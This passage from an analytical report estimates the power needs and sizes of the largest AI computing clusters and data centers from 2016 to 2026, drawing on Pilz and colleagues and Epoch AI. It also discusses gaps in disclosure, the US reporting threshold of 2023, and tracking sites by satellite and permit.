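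48 MW ÷ (400 W × 2.03) ≈ 59,000 A100s

or more than twice the reported number.

A more recent test uses a figure from an owner. SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, has a second site in Memphis, Colossus 2. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a SpaceX securities filing lists about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors there with about 210 MW of "compute power". That is 1,900 watts per processor. Epoch AI takes "compute power" to mean the servers without the network between them. If each chip has the usual rating of 1,200 watts, the servers need 1.6 times as much power as the chips. Epoch AI had calculated almost the same ratio, 1.53, from Nvidia's specifications. It adds 14% for the network and other equipment, then multiplies by a PUE of 1.4:

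1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44

Epoch AI's PUE is much higher than the 1.10 that Pilz and colleagues use for 2025, partly because it is meant to reflect full load on a hot day, while published PUEs are averages over a year. At a PUE of 1.4, the cluster of 24,576 H100s would need 49 MW instead of 40.

Pilz and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between the power that owners disclosed and the power they calculated for the same machines. The formula therefore separates large machines from small ones well. But the correlation would be just as high if every estimate were 30% too large, so it doesn't rule out the kind of error found for Summit.

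### Why power grew more slowly than speed

From 2019 to 2025, the power that the leading machines needed grew 2.0-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.6 to 2.2. Their peak speed per watt improved 1.34-fold a year (1.25 to 1.43). Since speed grew 2.54-fold, the rates should fit together like this:

growth in power = growth in speed ÷ growth in speed per watt = 2.54 ÷ 1.34 ≈ 1.9

Pilz and colleagues also give a doubling time of 13 months for power, or 1.9-fold growth per year. The difference from 2.0 is well within the interval.

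Power grew more slowly than speed because each new chip did more arithmetic per watt. Peak 16-bit speed per watt rose from 0.42 TFLOP/s for the V100 to 0.78 for the A100 and 1.41 for the H100. An H100 is 7.9 times as fast as a V100 but draws 2.3 times as much power. Similarly, one of Meta's H100 clusters is 19 times as fast as OpenAI's V100 machine but draws 5.5 times as much power.

Total power still rose because the machines had more chips and each chip drew more power. The number of chips grew 1.60-fold a year, and power per chip accounts for the remaining growth of about 1.2-fold a year. Rated power per chip rose at about the same rate, from 300 watts for the V100 to 700 watts for the H100 five years later.

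More efficient buildings contributed little. The PUEs that Pilz and colleagues assumed fell from 1.22 in 2019 to 1.10 in 2025, less than 2% a year. A PUE can't go below 1, so eliminating the remaining overhead would save only another 9%.

The method applies the same factor of 2.03 to every generation of chip, so it does not account for changes in the servers. If the factor for V100 machines was lower, as Summit's figures suggest, then power grew somewhat faster than the study found and efficiency grew somewhat more slowly.

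### From 100 MW to the first gigawatt

Pilz and colleagues date the first machines above 100 MW to 2024. They put xAI's first Colossus at about 300 MW in March 2025, as much as 250,000 American households use. This too is a calculated figure:

200,000 × 700 W × 2.03 × 1.10 ≈ 313 MW

Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists 278 MW for the same 200,000 chips. That figure covers IT power but not cooling, so the two estimates are largely consistent.

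Epoch AI has identified the site with the most IT power at each date since mid-2024. It bases most of its figures on permits, company statements and satellite images. The cooling equipment visible in the images lets it estimate how much heat a building can remove. The last two rows come from later updates to its data.

| Date | Site | Owner | IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion, Nebraska | Google | 237 |
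| February 2025 | Colossus 1, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 278 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 398 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 626 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 910 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 946 |
| October 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 |
| late 2026, exact date unknown | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 |

A line fitted to the first six records shows power growing 2.3-fold a year (90% interval 1.9 to 2.7), or doubling every ten months. Six points are a small sample, and each is uncertain. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and 80% of its dates to be within six months. When it randomly varied the dates and power figures to reflect these errors, most of the resulting growth rates fell between 1.5-fold and 2.9-fold a year.

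The record for computing capacity, which Epoch AI tracks separately, grew 3.3-fold a year over almost the same period. Because the record for power grew 2.3-fold a year, computing per watt at the record sites improved about 1.4-fold a year (3.3 ÷ 2.3). Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives the same rate, roughly 40% a year, for AI hardware in general.

#### Which site was first

By facility power, the first gigawatt site was probably New Carlisle, where Amazon runs its own Trainium2 chips for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that five more buildings began operating on about March 23, 2026, which brought the IT power to 910 MW. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a PUE of 1.2 for Amazon's sites, so the facility needed

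910 × 1.2 ≈ 1,090 MW

The margin is thin, because at a PUE of 1.09, Google's 2025 average across its data centers, the total would have been 992 MW. The date is also uncertain, because Epoch AI inferred it from how long earlier buildings at the site had taken to finish. Colossus 2 had 490 MW of IT power in April 2026 and 946 MW by mid-June. With cooling, the June figure comes to about 1,320 MW at Epoch AI's default PUE of 1.4 for such sites. The two dates are less than three months apart, so Colossus 2 could have reached a gigawatt first.

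New Carlisle reached a gigawatt of IT power in October 2026, when Epoch AI assumes two more buildings opened. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated on November 6, listed New Carlisle at 1,037 MW, still ahead of Colossus 2 at 946 MW. Epoch AI has since raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW without saying when the extra capacity came into use.

A looser definition would add other candidates. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of more than 1 GW for Google's data centers around Columbus, Ohio. But these data centers are on several campuses, and only about 500 MW of the total is for AI. Companies also announce "gigawatt campuses" that they have barely begun to build.

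Either way, the 1 GW milestone came earlier than the trend to 2025 implied. If facility power had doubled each year from 300 MW in March 2025, it would have reached 1 GW around the end of 2026. Growth may slow again, since the three record sites that Epoch AI expects in 2028 have only about half the power that its trend of doubling every ten months would predict. This is weak evidence, because construction plans that far ahead often change.

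#### What a gigawatt can run

With the 2025 PUE of 1.10, a gigawatt of facility power would be enough for

1,000 MW ÷ (700 W × 2.03 × 1.10) ≈ 640,000 H100s

or 26 of Meta's clusters. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* compares a gigawatt to the needs of around a million American homes. The household average that Pilz and colleagues use, 1.23 kW, gives about 810,000. The whole city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

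The power capacity of a gigawatt site is an upper limit on what one training run there could use, because the site may not be a single cluster. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they are near each other, usually within 10 km, and share an owner or operator, even if no network connects them. Some of the chips may also be running finished models for customers.

### Today's largest site and the largest of 2023

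The largest 2023 site in Epoch AI's data is Microsoft's Iowa campus, which had 95 MW of IT power after a second building opened around June. Google's sites in Storey County, Nevada, and Papillion had 81 and 79 MW. Colossus 2, the largest site now, has

1,246 ÷ 95 ≈ 13

times as much IT power as the Iowa campus had then. Epoch AI concentrates on data centers that opened in 2024 or later, so it may have missed a larger one from 2023, in which case the true ratio is lower.

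Comparing Colossus 2 with a single cluster from 2023 makes the growth look much greater:

| Compared with | IT power (MW) | Colossus 2 is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Iowa campus, 2023 | 95 | 13 |
| One Meta H100 cluster | 35 | 36 |
| Eagle | 20 | 61 |

The last two rows use the formula with 2.03. The factor of 13 is the fairest figure for sites because it compares one whole campus with another.

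Power estimates also give a clue to how many H100s Microsoft had around Eagle. Epoch AI lists a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, with OpenAI among its users and 40 MW of IT power from April 2023. This is probably the Arizona site where, according to Ontiveros and colleagues, Microsoft opened its first H100 building for OpenAI that year. If H100s filled it, there was room for

40 MW ÷ (700 W × 2.03) ≈ 28,000 H100s

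about twice as many as Eagle used in its Linpack test. An error of a factor of 1.4 in the power would put the number anywhere between 20,000 and 39,000. Microsoft may also have left part of the space empty or used it for other computers, as it apparently did in the Iowa building that held the A100s.

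## How much of the record is missing

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset contains only 10 to 20% of the AI supercomputer capacity that existed in early 2025. It probably covers a larger share of the very largest clusters, because companies that describe only some of their machines usually pick the biggest. Undisclosed clusters can only make the recorded maximum too low.

### How Pilz and colleagues measured coverage

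They compared the dataset with four outside sources:

| Compared with | Share that the dataset covers |
|---|---|
| Estimated production of AI chips through 2024 | 9% to 12.5% |
| Chips that eight large companies reportedly owned at the end of 2024 | 14% to 16% |
| A market research firm's estimates of China's total 16-bit computing power, 2020 to 2024 | 10% to 20% |
| The 25 largest training runs known in March 2025 | possible cluster for 12, confirmed for 9 |

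For the first comparison, Pilz and colleagues divided the number of chips of each type in the dataset by an estimate of how many the manufacturer had made. Press reports suggest 2.5 to 4.5 million H100s, and the dataset has 830,000, including H200s. Those counts give coverage of 18 to 33%, although they report 20 to 37%. Coverage is about 12% for A100s and under 4% for Google's TPUs (95,000 of more than 4 million). Google doesn't publish its production, so the 4 million comes from a report of about 2 million TPUs in 2023 and an assumption that Google made the same number in 2024.

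Coverage of individual companies varies even more. The dataset includes 149,000 of the 350,000 H100s that Meta said it would own by the end of 2024, or 43%. It includes none of Apple's, which Pilz and colleagues estimate at 180,000 based on reported purchases of 22,500 eight-GPU servers. They put Microsoft's coverage between 14 and 25% by assuming that it bought 19% of Nvidia's output. Any error in the estimate of H100 production therefore affects this figure too, so it is not an independent check. They give Amazon's coverage as 10% in the text but zero in the table.

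The training-run test instead checks whether the dataset includes a cluster that the developer of each of the 25 models could have used. Nine models were marked as covered, and three more had a plausible but unconfirmed cluster. The count of nine is generous. Three of those clusters are in the dataset only because the developer described the training run, and the notes for four others use "likely" or "presumably". The nine models also include Gemini Ultra, which Google trained across several data centers on an undisclosed number of chips.

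These tests are more informative about 2024 than about the years before it. Only four of the 25 models came out by the end of 2023, and Nvidia shipped most of its H100s after that. Only the Chinese comparison has a figure for each year, with coverage of 14% in 2020, 12% in 2021, 13% in 2022 and 10% in 2023.

The dataset includes 235,000 of the estimated 1.5 to 3 million A100s produced. The rest would be enough for 50 to 110 more clusters of 25,000 chips each. Most of those chips were probably in smaller groups, but the totals alone don't rule out a cluster larger than any on record.

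### Who discloses, and why

Public laboratories usually have to account for what they buy, and they want scientists to apply for time on their machines. Pilz and colleagues therefore think they found a much larger share of government systems than of company ones. Public machines hold the overall record at the end of every year from 2017 to 2023, which may be partly because they are disclosed more often. A company could have built a system that surpassed Summit in 2019 or 2020 without outsiders noticing.

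A list based on public announcements overrepresents Nvidia's customers relative to Google. Companies that sell or rent out chips disclose clusters as advertising. Nvidia and AMD gain customers when a buyer talks about a successful project, while Google, which kept its TPUs in its own data centers in those years, had less reason to describe them. The dataset contains about 72,000 TPU v4 chips, but Google's engineers wrote that the company had dozens of TPU v4 pods, and even 24 pods would hold about 98,000 chips.

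The search method adds to this bias. Pilz and colleagues ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" in successive 12-day windows, then used a language model to pick out possible clusters from more than 20,000 web pages. Their search phrases included "V100 cluster", "A100 cluster" and "H100 cluster", but no equivalent for TPUs.

Advertising can also make a cluster look larger or more definite than it is. Amazon, for example, described its A100 clusters as having "more than 4,000" chips. Pilz and colleagues had to turn such phrases into numbers and explain their reasoning in the notes to each entry.

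AI developers used to describe their hardware in research papers, because readers expected to learn how an experiment was done. Such papers give the size of the job, which is only a minimum for the size of the machine. As competition grew, some developers, including OpenAI with GPT-4, stopped publishing even that. If the largest clusters became more secret over time, the record understates growth. For example, if the largest company machine at the end of 2023 was twice as fast as Eagle, growth since SaturnV in 2016 would be 2.8-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, unless the largest machine in 2016 was also twice as fast as the record shows.

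Meta is overrepresented in the record relative to its share of the chips because it kept publishing details of its clusters. The dataset covers 43% of Meta's H100s but only 5% of Google's. Ranking the companies by their recorded clusters would therefore place Meta too high.

Chinese owners had reason to disclose less. In the late 2010s and early 2020s, announcements of new supercomputers often led to US sanctions. The United States put the server maker Sugon, the chip designer Phytium and several national supercomputing centers on its Entity List, which restricts exports to them. China stopped submitting machines to the Top500 in 2022. That October, the United States restricted exports of AI chips, which gave owners of smuggled chips another reason to keep quiet.

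The number of Chinese systems added to the dataset fell in 2021 and 2022, then rose again in 2024. Coverage fell only slightly in the market research comparison, so secrecy may have hidden particular machines without much changing the overall share covered. Secrecy also makes the entries harder to check. Epoch AI removes the names of Chinese clusters from the public data and rounds their figures to one significant digit so that owners won't take down the original pages. A cluster of 14,000 chips appears as 10,000, and one of 15,000 as 20,000.

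### What Top500 and MLPerf can prove

A benchmark result is better evidence than a press release, because the owner had to run the machine to get it. The Top500 also lists each machine's accelerator core count. Pilz and colleagues divided this by the number of cores per chip to get a chip count for machines whose owners never published one.

The Top500 list is nevertheless a poor guide to company clusters. A Linpack run takes up engineers' time and a machine that could be training models or serving customers, and many companies prefer to announce their machines in a blog post. The machines that hold the company record for 2020, 2021 and 2022 have no Top500 results and are known from their owners' announcements. A high rank is also weak evidence of AI performance, because Linpack uses 64-bit arithmetic. HPL-MxP, a version of Linpack that allows lower precision, would be a fairer test, but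 few owners have adopted it.

MLPerf measures actual AI training, but a company can enter any part of a machine. Inflection's result used 3,584 GPUs of a planned 22,000, and Google's largest entries from Oklahoma used one pod out of eight. A Top500 entry may also cover only part of a machine, as Eagle's did. An entry in either benchmark therefore gives a machine's minimum size and the latest date it could have started running. A company's absence from them isn't evidence that it had no larger machine.

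### Wrong dates and double counting

Pilz and colleagues dated most clusters by the first report of their existence. They expect most of these dates to be a few weeks to a few months late.

The delay can also be much longer. If Meta's older research cluster had all its 22,000 V100s by the end of 2019, two years before Meta disclosed them, it was already more than 14 times as fast as Nvidia's SuperPOD, which holds the company record for that year.

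Double counting mainly affects totals. Pilz and colleagues left out 92 of their 825 entries as possible duplicates, meaning they saw more than a 25% chance that each described the same machine as another entry. Because that threshold is low, some of the 92 are probably separate clusters.

Upgrades can also cause double counting. Epoch AI creates a new entry when a cluster's performance rises by more than 20% or when the owner replaces most of its chips. Meta's Research SuperCluster could therefore appear once with 6,080 GPUs and again with 16,000. Adding the two would give 22,080 GPUs, 38% too many, so the analysis drops the older entry once the newer one starts.

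Neither mistake changes which machine is largest, but treating several sites as one cluster could. Pilz and colleagues excluded 36 entries because their chips were not, or might not have been, at a single site.

### The US reporting threshold of October 2023

In 2023 the US government tried to get this information directly from owners. Under Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), the Department of Commerce had to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. Until the department wrote its own definition, the requirement applied to machines in a single data center with network connections of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

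The network condition was easy to meet, since each GPU server in OpenAI's 2020 machine already had 400 gigabits per second. The speed condition was not:

10^20 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic

10^20 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) ≈ 50,500 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic

The order counted "integer or floating-point operations" without naming a precision. It didn't mention sparsity either, which doubles an H100's advertised speed again. The table shows what share of the threshold the largest company clusters of the period reached under each reading:

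| Cluster | Chips | 16-bit | 8-bit | 8-bit with sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's speed test | 50,944 TPU v5es | 10% | 20% | – |
| Eagle | 14,400 H100s | 14% | 28% | 57% |
| Inflection, planned | 22,000 H100s | 22% | 44% | 87% |
| One Meta H100 cluster | 24,576 H100s | 24% | 49% | 97% |
| Google's A3, advertised maximum | 26,000 H100s | 26% | 51% | 103% |

No company cluster known to be running in 2023 met the threshold under any of these readings. Only the largest cluster size Google advertised would have met it, and that required sparsity. Among government machines, Aurora is a possible exception. Its roughly 64,000 Intel chips would slightly exceed 10^20 in 8-bit integer arithmetic by the chip's usual rating, but by November 2023 Argonne had tested only half of the machine.

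The order also covered clusters still under development, so Microsoft might have had to report the larger machine that included Eagle if the company planned to install more than about 50,000 H100s in it.

In September 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed a detailed rule in the Federal Register (2024). The rule counted operations "without sparsity" and raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. The rule did not specify numerical precision, which matters for a cluster the size of Colossus, the 100,000-GPU system xAI had by then. In 16-bit arithmetic, 100,000 H100s fall 1% short of the computing threshold, but in 8-bit they reach almost twice the required speed.

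The reports would not have filled the gaps in the public record, because the law behind the rule keeps companies' answers confidential. Answers to a mandatory survey that the department sent to AI developers in January 2024 were also confidential. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025).

### Permits and satellite images

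Outsiders now rely less on what companies choose to announce. Epoch AI looks for data centers in satellite images, where rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation distinguish them from warehouses. It then checks local permits. Diesel generators need an air quality permit in the United States, and the application often lists the number of generators and the power each provides.

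Cooling equipment gives another estimate, because nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, from which its model calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit gave the water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's usual conversion, 3 gallons per minute correspond to 4,396 watts of cooling, so the permit implies

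144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

The method can also produce large errors. Epoch AI first calculated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because it had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, so the model can't be used on them.

Coverage has nonetheless improved quickly. In late 2025, Epoch AI tracked 13 American sites, which accounted for about 15% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide. By September 2026, it tracked 86 sites, which accounted for 44%, according to its *AI data centers*. It estimates 46% for December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. The sites include one that Huawei runs in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, so the approach also works for some Chinese owners.

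Even a good measurement of a building doesn't reveal what is inside. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists four types of TPU at that site, but these are estimates, and it marks Google DeepMind's use of the site as speculative. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who co-authored the dataset, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power because they don't easily show the number of chips, their type or their power consumption. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* accepts that the images don't show the chips, but defends them as a check on construction dates and a rough guide to a site's capacity. It cites cases where companies' announcements didn't match activity on the ground.

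### What could still come out about 2016 to 2023

The older clusters are harder to study this way. The Federation of American Scientists concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may be in buildings with no distinctive features. SaturnV, which needed 350 kW in 2016, and one of Meta's H100 clusters, which needed about 40 MW, are both below that threshold. Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024.

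Old satellite images and permits survive, and they could rule out some sites. If a Microsoft campus in West Des Moines had cooling for less than 20 MW in the summer of 2022, it could not have run 25,000 A100s at full power. But the images couldn't show which campus OpenAI used if two had enough cooling.

A power figure can't settle the number of chips either, unless the type is known. By Pilz and colleagues' method, the 25,000 A100s attributed to the Iowa machine need 20.3 MW before cooling. The same supply could run quite different clusters:

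| Chip | Number that 20.3 MW can run | 16-bit peak (EFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 33,300 | 4.2 |
| A100 | 25,000 | 7.8 |
| H100 | 14,300 | 14.1 |

The date would narrow the choice of chip, since a building that filled up in 2021 can't have held H100s. But the power estimate is usually uncertain by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, which would still leave a range of 18,000 to 35,000 A100s. Both of SemiAnalysis's figures for the GPT-4 cluster, 20,000 and 25,000, fall within that range.

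So far, late disclosures have settled more of these questions than hardware sales have. In 2020, Google gave a full account of its 2017 and 2018 TPU pods, and in 2024 Microsoft's technology chief confirmed that OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on the machine announced in 2020. The A100 racks that came up for sale in 2026 did not settle the size of the GPT-4 machine, so an exact GPU count would probably have to come from Microsoft, OpenAI or someone who worked on it.
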